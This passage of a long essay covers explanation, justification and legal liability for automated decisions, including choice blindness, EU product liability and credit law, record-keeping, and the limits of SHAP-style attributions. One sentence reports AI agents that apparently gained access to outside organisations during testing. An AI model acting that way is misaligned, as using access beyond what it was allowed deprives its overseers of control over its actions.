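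People will even explain choices they didn't make, an effect known as choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. Some who didn't notice justified their choice by features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings.

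Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket (*Magic at the Marketplace*). Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

The people in these experiments made quick choices about things that hardly mattered to them. A loan officer with a file and a written policy has more to go on. The photograph experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong about the choices they did make. Still, the experiments make it hard to assume that someone who gives a fluent, honest reason is reporting what caused the decision.

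If people's reasons are unreliable in this way, it seems unfair to reject a model because its explanation may leave out some of what influenced its decision. A judge passing sentence names the factors that counted most without describing how their brain worked. A model's explanation could likewise list the main factors and their weights. On this argument, the law should base the transparency it demands on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. A stricter rule for machines could keep accurate systems out of hospitals and courts for failing a test that doctors and judges would also fail.

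One objection is that a single credit model can repeat its mistake on thousands of applicants. But a ruling by a country's highest court also affects everyone in the same legal position, and nobody requires the judges to reveal their unconscious motives. Another objection is that people can lose their jobs for bad decisions and software can't. A possible answer is that software doesn't need the threat of punishment because it can't be bribed and has no career to advance. But the companies that build and use the software have plenty of incentives to give convenient explanations.

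A developer can rerun a model on the same case in seconds, changing only the defendant's race. Nobody can do this with a judge, so it isn't unfair to demand the test only from the developer.

### Acceptable reasons that hide discrimination

Babic and Cohen answer the double-standard argument in a similar way. They discuss the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen's argument that judges can be sincere in two ways, by stating the reason that actually led to the decision or by stating a reason that justifies it. Mathilde Cohen thinks courts rarely need the first kind of sincerity. Babic and Cohen reply by returning to the woman who gave a man's height as her reason for turning him down. If she defended herself by saying that height is an acceptable reason, though it wasn't hers, he would feel that she was being too clever.

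Their example of a judge who cites a lack of remorse only against Black defendants is more serious, and a lender could do the same. Suppose 200 applicants have nearly the same credit score and finances, and 100 of them live in each of two neighbourhoods. The lender refuses 60 from the first neighbourhood and 20 from the second, and every refusal letter cites the applicant's low score. Each letter gives a true and legitimate reason, but 80 people in the second neighbourhood got loans with nearly the same score. No applicant could see this from their own letter, although a regulator with all 200 files could.

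The example shows that a lender can discriminate while having an acceptable reason for each refusal. It is a weaker objection to Hadfield's full position, because a decision that depended on the applicant's neighbourhood would break her rule against illegitimate factors. Under her proposal, someone has to enforce that rule by comparing cases, since the justifications won't reveal the pattern.

Babic and Cohen claim that the law can demand sincerity of algorithms, though not of judges, but they show this only for interpretable models. In their example, a law school that used a simple threshold could report its exact reason for a decision, while one that used a neural network could only rerun the network with different scores. Demanding sincerity therefore mostly means demanding that organisations choose interpretable models where they can.

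### Justifying a kidney queue

Babic and Cohen now defend justification themselves. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) still rejects LIME and SHAP and favours interpretable models for critical decisions. But developers are unlikely to replace large models that handle text and images with simple ones, and may be unable to. For these large models, the paper argues that organisations should give justifying reasons and stop promising motivating ones.

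In one example, John donates blood only because the blood service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His plan would work, but it could put other people at risk, and his doctor could test him just as well, so he has no good justification for donating.

People also trust many things they don't understand. Researchers still don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. Babic had already made this comparison at a 2022 conference, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. Conversely, understanding a system can destroy trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple and fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this algorithm,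 even though everyone could see how it worked.

Their main example is a patient called Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. To justify his place, the hospital would have to discuss how much he needs one, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he is likely to live, and how he compares with other patients. It might also rule out certain considerations, such as race or religion, whatever the consequences. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom. Babic and his co-authors find it hard to see how anyone could justify that order.

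A hospital that had tossed coins could say the procedure was neutral, even if the results were lopsided. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would normally be wrong for organs. A justification may therefore have to cover the procedure, the pattern of results, or both. Looking at the pattern partly answers the problem of the biased judge, because it doesn't rely on the reason given in any single case.

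It also raises questions about causes again. In another example, a hospital decides to treat the sickest flu patients first and finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The hospital's reason may still be good if the white patients really are sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell which is true by moral reasoning alone. Someone has to investigate how the measure works, which is partly a technical question.

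Babic and his co-authors would not require a justification for every automated decision. They think individual stock trades don't need one, but someone refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. In cases between these, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal to a higher court. Gillis and Simons, writing about the GDPR, also make justification the guiding idea. They think the kind of explanation an organisation gives should depend on who is justifying what to whom, and they put more weight on accountability for whole systems than on technical explanations to individuals.

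Babic and colleagues say that if an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are morally blameworthy. But someone would first have to work out who those people are, and an unjustified ranking could result from an error that none of them could have foreseen. Still, their view means that a hospital that can't justify Tom's place in the queue can't use the model's opacity as an excuse, because it owed him moral reasons for that place, and looking inside the model would not have provided them.

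### Justification in EU credit law

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that EU law already requires lenders to justify their decisions. He relies on the right to an explanation in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive. He thinks it applies to credit decisions instead of Article 86 of the AI Act, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

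A lender might try to comply by telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to the refusal. Or it might publish the average weights its model uses, which could show that income counts for half even though credit history decided this applicant's case. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria have accepted average weights under similar wording in the GDPR. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because the lender formally complies but the borrower learns nothing they can use. He and a colleague showed lawyers the output of explanation methods, and the lawyers were unsure what to make of it.

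Górski wants the lender to state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and to connect them in an argument. He compares this with the use of expert witnesses in Polish courts. A court may nearly always follow the expert, but it can't justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. Similarly, a bank that buys a credit score from an agency should have to say why it accepted the score.

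His reading of the directive is open to dispute. He points out that the explanation must cover the "significance" and "effects" of the automated processing as well as its "logic", but those words could simply mean how much the score affected the decision. His argument from purpose is more convincing. Borrowers have a right to give their view of the assessment, and that right is worth little if they don't know what arguments they have to answer.

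Górski wants the right to cover both a justification and an account of what happened. That fits the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which also requires an account of what the company actually did. A lender in the EU therefore can't give whatever legitimate reason fits the file, as the looser version of Hadfield's view would allow.

He also suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to help keep them accurate. This would be cheap, but it could give lenders a persuasive reason for every refusal, including discriminatory ones. Babic and his co-authors think people should write justifications themselves, partly because they doubt that machines can choose between competing moral principles.

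If a lender's employee had to write a justification for the loan applicant, the lender would have to explain why it trusted a credit score of 580 from a bureau whose files sometimes contain other people's debts. If it couldn't, it might have been careless. The applicant could use the lack of an explanation as evidence of moral fault, or of negligence in a legal claim, though the lender's liability would have to come from a law other than the one requiring the justification.

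## The case for assigning responsibility through liability rules and records

If a glass bottle explodes in someone's hand, a court can make the manufacturer pay for the injury without anyone finding the flaw in the glass, because lawmakers have already decided that the manufacturer bears the cost of such accidents. On one view, they should treat AI systems in much the same way. Liability rules would determine in advance who answers for a harm, organisations would have to keep records of who did what, and nobody would have to wait for researchers to explain the model. Nissenbaum's proposal to make software developers strictly liable belongs to this tradition, and the European Union has now adopted a version of it for some harms.

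### What an injured patient has to prove

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in chest X-rays. The software marks a patient's X-ray as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that was already visible on the first X-ray and has since spread.

Claims for medical injuries usually depend on fault. The details vary between countries, but in a typical negligence claim against the hospital the patient would have to prove:

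- that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute
- that the radiologist's work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent radiologist
- that they suffered an injury
- that proper care would probably have prevented it.

The second point is often the hardest to prove. If most competent radiologists would have missed the tumour, or would have trusted software with such a good record, the claim fails even though the software was wrong. The patient could sue the developer for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the company designed, tested or described its software carelessly, and the company holds most of the evidence.

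Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether anyone was careless. The patient would have to prove:

- that the software was defective
- that they suffered an injury
- that the defect caused it.

A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still have to pay, but not for every mistake. Any system that reads X-rays will miss some tumours, so one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. The patient would have a better case if tests showed that the software missed 12 in every 100 tumours of this size when the developer had advertised 4. Both kinds of claim also require the patient to show that treatment eight months earlier would have made a difference. Cancer specialists would have to judge that, because even a perfect explanation of the model wouldn't show it.

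### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces strict liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so the patient's claim may depend on when the software first went on sale, or on whether a later update changed it substantially.

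Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Article 4 of the new European Union directive settles the question by listing software among the products it covers. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

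Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that could go wrong. A product also isn't defective just because someone has released a better one.

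These rules close much of the legal side of Matthias's responsibility gap. Matthias argued that a manufacturer can't answer for what a machine learns after it leaves the factory. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software still under its control, including updates.

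One defence does resemble Matthias's argument. A developer doesn't have to compensate the patient if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The developer's own knowledge makes no difference. Member states can restrict this defence.

Under the directive, the patient also doesn't have to divide causal responsibility among those involved. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the others. A radiologist's carelessness doesn't reduce the developer's liability. A hospital that only uses the software isn't a manufacturer, but it can become one by building a system for its own use or by substantially modifying someone else's. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient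 can sue the importer.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient still has to prove that the software was defective, but the developer has the test results. Article 9 therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The first X-ray, with its visible tumour and the software's "clear" result, might be enough. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. Under the recitals, that evidence can include new documents that the developer has to compile from what it already holds.

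Under Article 10, courts must sometimes presume what the patient would otherwise have to prove. They must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, as the exploding bottle did. Once the patient has established a defect, courts must presume that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

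Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The recitals note that machine learning can cause such difficulty, and say the patient need not explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with good test results. So if nobody can explain the model, the patient has less to prove, and the developer has a financial reason to understand its product.

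### National laws

Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some are late. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reported in September that Lithuania and Croatia had adopted laws and that twelve other states had drafts. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey from about the summer of 2026, reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

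A delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive when they sue a private company. National courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, but an Austrian patient might have to argue about points that the German law settles. The national laws may also vary. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts published by June differed on the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm such as pain, and how much companies must disclose.

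### Refused loans and jobs

The loan applicant can't use the directive, whichever country they live in. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person doesn't use professionally. The applicant lost the chance to buy a house, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and the recitals exclude it. They also exclude discrimination and breaches of privacy unless these cause one of the listed harms, so someone rejected for a job by a biased hiring system usually can't use the directive either.

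Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant who became clinically depressed after the refusal might try to claim for that. But the applicant would have to persuade a court that a credit model is unsafe because it refused a loan. The credit file that wrongly listed the stranger's debt probably isn't a defective product either, because according to the recitals, information is not a product.

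The applicant therefore has to rely on other law, such as data protection, discrimination or negligence rules. These usually require proof that someone broke a duty, and the directive does not help the applicant get that evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with this problem. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. This could have helped a job applicant with a discrimination claim.

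The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act doesn't create a general right to compensation, so it can't replace the withdrawn rules for someone who has lost money.

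A revived proposal might not help the loan applicant much either. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that covers testing and development. That would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in use, but the applicant faces a different gap.

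### Records of the whole process

A negligence or discrimination claim depends on what people did and knew, so the applicant needs records of both. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that accountability requires traceability, meaning that people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers built it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. A log of the credit model's calculations would meet only part of this requirement, because the lender would also have to show how the model came to have its inputs and cutoff.

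Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe what organisations should record at each stage of the decision-making process. They call a process "reviewable" if its records let outsiders assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing such a decision asks whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and had the facts right. The judge generally doesn't ask whether the outcome was right, and officials have no general duty to give reasons.

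If the lender were a public body, its reliance on a stranger's debt could fail that last test. A reviewer could find the mistake in the model's input data without knowing how the model combined them. Cobbe and colleagues think the same way of examining a process would work for both public bodies and private companies, though they don't want to impose public law standards on the companies.

Their first stage, commissioning, begins before anyone builds a model. Managers should record what problem they want the system to solve, what risks they considered and what they agreed with suppliers. In one Australian case, an applicant couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside company that treated it as protected intellectual property. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want buyers to be able to audit suppliers or compel them to provide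 information.

Developers should record where a model's data came from, how they prepared it, which methods they tried and how they tested the model. These records also preserve choices about values. The developers of COMPAS defended it as fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Its critics looked only at defendants who committed no further offence, and pointed out that COMPAS had rated over twice as large a share of the Black defendants as of the white ones medium or high risk. A system can't in practice meet both standards, so other people need to know which one the developers chose and why.

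The decision-making stage covers the model's inputs and outputs, what the employee saw and did, and what happened afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. If the log showed that Herbert had only two minutes for each application, it would be evidence about his employer's choices as well as his own.

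The last stage is investigation. The organisation should keep its audit results and a record of what it changed in response, what it disclosed, and to whom.

Recording everything would be a mistake because irrelevant detail could overwhelm investigators and a large store of personal data would create its own risks. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will review them. To keep such records, organisations must guess what people will later ask. If they guess badly, the records may be incomplete and misleading about where the fault lies.

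### The records behind one refused loan

An investigator who wanted to know who should answer for the refused loan would need records from several organisations:

| Record | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The credit file as the lender received it, with the source of each debt | Bureau and lender | How the stranger's debt reached the model |
| Earlier complaints about mixed-up files | Bureau | Whether the bureau knew of the problem |
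| Contracts for the model and the credit data | Lender and suppliers | Who had agreed to check the data |
| Risk assessment | Lender | Whether anyone had considered mistakes in credit files |
| Training data and test results | Developer | How the model performs when a file contains errors |
| Minutes of the meeting that set the cutoff | Lender | Who chose it, and on what grounds |
| Inputs, output, model version and settings for this application | Lender, developer or cloud provider | Whether a correct file would have changed the result |
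| The employee's screen, time spent and power to overrule | Lender | Whether the employee could have noticed the mistake |
| The refusal letter and later correspondence | Lender | What the lender did once it knew |

The saved inputs and model version would let the investigator run the application again with the stranger's debt removed. If the model then approved the loan, that would be strong evidence that the mistake caused the refusal. The other records would help show who was at fault. For example, if 30 people had complained to the bureau about the same kind of mix-up and it had done nothing, the applicant would have a much better negligence claim against the bureau than against the employee. An explanation that ranked the credit score first would be consistent with either of them being at fault.

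The mistake entered the bureau's files before the lender saw them, so it also has to be traced between organisations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises an approach that Singh, Cobbe and Norval call decision provenance, which means tracking data through all the connected systems that contribute to a decision, and on to the decision's effects.

Someone still has to judge what the records show. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical definition of traceability as the degree to which each part of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", but points out that the record alone can't determine whether it succeeds. Minutes might show that a committee set the cutoff to increase profits, but a court, a regulator or the public would have to decide whether that was an acceptable reason.

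### Paying for harm and being at fault

Strict liability settles who pays, but the victim may also want to know who was at fault. The developer could compensate the patient for the missed tumour without anyone deciding whether the developer, the hospital or the radiologist behaved badly. The developer may have done nothing wrong, and the money may come from its insurer. Baum and colleagues thought April should have someone to hold to account for her rejection, and a payment from an insurer wouldn't give her that.

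The directive leaves the patient free to bring a negligence claim as well, and documents disclosed in one case may show what the developer knew. The developer could settle early to keep those documents private. That would help a patient who needs money for treatment, but it would make it harder for anyone to find out what went wrong.

Discrimination is harder to separate from reasons. An employer can discriminate by rejecting people because of their age, or by applying a neutral rule that puts older people at an unjustified disadvantage. Comparing all the applicants can reveal the disadvantage, but the employer then has to give a reason that justifies the rule. To show that the employer used age itself, an investigator has to know what the system responded to.

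Sometimes reading the software's rules is enough to reveal discrimination. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) describes a US case in which hiring software allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. A black-box model may have no such rule to read, so an investigator would have to change applicants' ages and rerun the model, which amounts to producing a counterfactual explanation.

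Reasons also matter in welfare decisions, where the letter to the claimant may be the only public account of how an agency applied the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks such letters against the rules for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the rules into logical statements. The system also translates the facts of the case and the agency's stated reason, and a program called a solver looks for contradictions. If the agency wrote that it had refused a household because its income was above $2,000, when the legal limit for that household was $2,500, the solver would report a contradiction and identify the rule involved.

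Using 50 appeal cases, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. A faulty explanation doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since the household might have been ineligible for another reason. But it gives the claimant specific grounds for appeal, and the agency is responsible for the letter whatever the software did. The check would miss a letter that cited a valid rule the agency hadn't used.

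### Who holds the evidence

Record-keeping also relies on the organisations under investigation. Rana points out that rejected applicants often don't know whether anyone read their application, which data the system used or which version assessed them. The organisation that bought or built the system has that information, and if it expects a lawsuit, it has a reason to keep few records or to record only what makes it look careful.

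The Product Liability Directive partly deals with this by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never tested its software on small tumours has no results to hand over. Under the recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks the logging equipment the law requires. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that duty. None of these presumptions applies to the loan.

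Even an honest organisation may be unable to reconstruct its own decision. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender may buy a service from one company, which runs it on a second company's model with data from a third. The lender's logs often show what it sent and received, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. The supplier may since have replaced the model, and a system that the lender tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without a record of the changes, nobody may be able to say which version refused the applicant.

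The same problem can arise in the patient's case, where the developer is the defendant but the hospital may have the only log of what the software displayed that day. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the patient's access to the log could depend on the country.

Organisations can prevent some of this through their contracts. The lender could refuse to buy a model unless the supplier agreed to keep each version and hand over the records of any disputed decision. But the lender has little reason to insist on this if missing evidence mainly hurts applicants. Lawmakers could change that by extending the directive's approach to cover credit. If a lender couldn't produce the records of a refusal, a court would presume that the refusal was wrong unless the lender proved otherwise.

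## Do explanations report what produced the decision?

A lender's model refuses anyone who has both a low income and high debts, and approves everyone else. An applicant who has both applies, and the model refuses. Anyone can see how this model works, so it is a good test of the methods people use to explain more complicated ones.

To state how much each factor contributed, the lender could use Baseline Shapley, a simple relative of SHAP described in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). The lender picks another person as a reference, starts from that person's details, and swaps in the applicant's one at a time. It records how much each swap changes the output, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. As with SHAP, it then averages each detail's effect over both orders.

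If a reference person has a high income and low debts, swapping in the applicant's income first changes nothing, because a low income alone doesn't lead to refusal. Swapping in the debts then moves the output from 0 to 1. In the other order, the debts change nothing and the income moves the output from 0 to 1. Each factor changes the output in one of the two orders, so each gets ½.

If the reference person has low debts but the same low income as the applicant, swapping the debts moves the output from 0 to 1 and swapping the incomes changes nothing, whichever is swapped first. Debt therefore gets a score of 1 and income gets 0. If the reference person has a high income but the same high debts as the applicant, the scores are reversed.

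| Reference person | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | ½ | ½ |
| Low income, low debts | 0 | 1 |
| High income, high debts | 1 | 0 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the main reason for the refusal changes. None of the rows is wrong. An applicant who asks why the lender approved a colleague on the same salary should hear about the debts. One who asks why it approved a richer friend with similar debts should hear about income. If the letter gives only the sentence "Your debts were the main reason", the applicant can't tell which question it answers.

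SHAP usually averages over a reference group, so its explanation depends on who is in the group. The loan applicant's explanation changed when the reference group changed from all the lender's customers to people from one town.

*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows the same effect on real credit data. It explains a model's output for one borrower by comparing the borrower with all applicants, with only those who defaulted, and with only those who repaid. Each input's importance depended on the comparison group. The results for all applicants and for those who repaid were the most alike, because most applicants had repaid.

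No reference is obviously the right one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral starting point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an explanation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes comparing a refused applicant with a point in the range that the model approves, which is sensible because the applicant wants to know why they didn't get the loan. But the lender would approve all three reference people in the table, so the proposal doesn't determine which of them to use.

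Even with a fixed reference, the weights can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone with a low income or high debts. Compared with someone who has neither problem, the applicant again gets ½ for each factor, because whichever detail is added first moves the output from 0 to 1. Paying off the debts would be enough to get a loan from the first lender, but the applicant would also need a higher income to get one from the second. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives the same example with loan size and income. SHAP gives each a weight of 0.5 whether changing one is enough or both must change, but a counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two cases.

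### When explanations disagree

People who work with these methods have known for years that the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had seen explanations disagree about the same output. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another. In a later online study of 24 data scientists, participants in 86% of responses described an arbitrary way of choosing between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had none.

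Some of these conflicts are harmless. LIME gives the slope of a line and SHAP gives a share of a difference, so their raw numbers can't be compared, and nearly all the data scientists in the interviews knew this. They worried when the methods gave different top factors, ranked the factors differently, or gave them opposite signs. Even then, both explanations may be correct answers to different questions. But an applicant sees only one and doesn't know another exists.

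SHAP can also give different explanations of the same decision. An exact calculation usually takes too long, so the software draws a sample of reference people, and a different sample can produce a different ranking of factors. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran the calculation several times for the same people and the same model. In their main example, a model refuses credit, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. The top three factors in one run are the amount she wants to borrow, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while in another they are her savings, her current account and her credit history.

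How often this happens depends on the data. In a set of 45,000 credit records, two runs on the same neural network gave different leading factors in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of drawing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, of German borrowers and diabetes patients, the usual leading factor came first in 96–97% of runs. These figures are for one type of network and samples of 100 reference people, a size common in SHAP's tutorials.

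Lenders could reduce the problem with little computation. In one setup, explaining the model's output for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single processor, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender could run the calculation five times for each refused applicant and report only the factors that consistently ranked highest. It could also replace the sample with a few typical customers, which makes the results much more stable. But Hwang and colleagues found that the top factors then often differed from those they got by comparing people with the full data. An explanation can therefore be consistent because each run distorts it in the same way.

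Retraining the model creates a further difficulty because, when two inputs rise and fall together, such as the number of missed payments and the amount overdue, equally accurate models can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Suppose one model relies more on missed payments and the other more on the amount overdue. A faithful ranking has to reflect which input each model relies on more. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, and a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable will be unfaithful to one of them.

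The result undermines a lender's general claim that missed payments matter more than overdue amounts. It is less of a problem for explaining one refusal, because a particular model made that decision and the explanation doesn't have to fit other models the lender could have trained.

### Whether the model used an input

Someone who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the model relied on a particular input, such as sex. A feature attribution can wrongly suggest either that the model relied on that input or that it did not.

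Some versions of SHAP give a share to inputs that the model doesn't use. These versions average the model's outputs for people in the data who share some of the applicant's details, instead of swapping details between people. Suppose a model uses only debt, and the only customer in the data from a certain village also has by far the highest debts. Either detail is enough to identify her, and so to know that the model refuses her. The calculation therefore divides the refusal equally between her village and her debts, although the model would have refused her wherever she lived.

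Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with a simple model that predicts how diabetes progresses. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but this version of the calculation still gave them shares. They warn that an analyst checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model uses an input it does not. Baseline Shapley avoids this mistake because swapping an unused input never changes the output. But swapping can create people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

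The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. So when both are yes, A alone guarantees the output of 1.

SHAP starts from the average of the four possible outputs, 0.75. Learning A first raises the expected output to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. A's two changes average to 0, so its share is 0. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. SHAP therefore attributes the whole 0.25 difference from the average to B, even though A settled the result and B couldn't have changed it.

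SHAP's defenders could say that the arithmetic correctly describes how the two inputs move the average. But a patient or an applicant who receives these figures will probably take them to describe their own case. Létoffé and colleagues therefore want to replace the averages with a definition from logic, in which an explanation is a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. In their example, A is such a set by itself, while B belongs to no such set and so counts as irrelevant. Their corrected SHAP scores build on this definition.

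The same definition also distinguishes the two lenders. At the first, the low income and the high debts guarantee a refusal only together, while at the second either one is enough. Nobody has to choose a reference person, but someone must establish that the output stays the same for every possible combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has. That is easy for a small decision tree and much harder for a large neural network.

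### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an attribution to predict whether changing a feature would help an applicant can be no better than guessing. Applicants often read attributions as this kind of advice. If income has a share of −0.25, for example, earning more seems likely to help.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, gives an average approval score of 0.55, and gives an applicant who earns $28,000 a score of 0.30. SHAP attributes the whole difference, −0.25, to income. That figure is calculated from the applicant's score and the average, so it doesn't show what the score would be at $30,000. Two models could have the same average and both give this applicant 0.30, but one could give 0.35 at $30,000 and the other 0.25. The applicant would get the same explanation from both,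 although a small pay rise would help with the first and hurt with the second.

The theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions, both of which SHAP satisfies. First, the shares must add up to the difference between this output and the average. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must get the share it would get if its function were the whole model. For any such method, one can construct a model with any chosen share for an input and any chosen behaviour near the applicant.

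It follows that someone who uses only the share to guess whether a higher income would help faces this limit:

(chance of being right if it would help) + (chance of being right if it would not) ≤ 1

Both chances are for the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, which reaches the same limit.

The theorem requires that the models under consideration be flexible enough to combine a few straight-line pieces with whatever the model does near the applicant, which neural networks of any reasonable size can do. It also requires that the input can take many values and that some of the reference people have values outside the range near the applicant. If the user knows that the model is linear, the limit doesn't apply and the attribution identifies the effect correctly. A gradient, which measures the slope of the model's output at the applicant's exact input values, also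 predicts the effect of a small enough change.

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. Even for a family of simple curves with one input, the share had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the explanations could be used to predict if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and a similar method were close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

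They recommend running the model many times with different values of the input in question. A lender that wants to tell an applicant whether a higher income would help can change only the income and look at the result. The impossibility applies to someone who has only the attribution, as the applicant does, but not to the lender, which has the model.

### Simple and complex models

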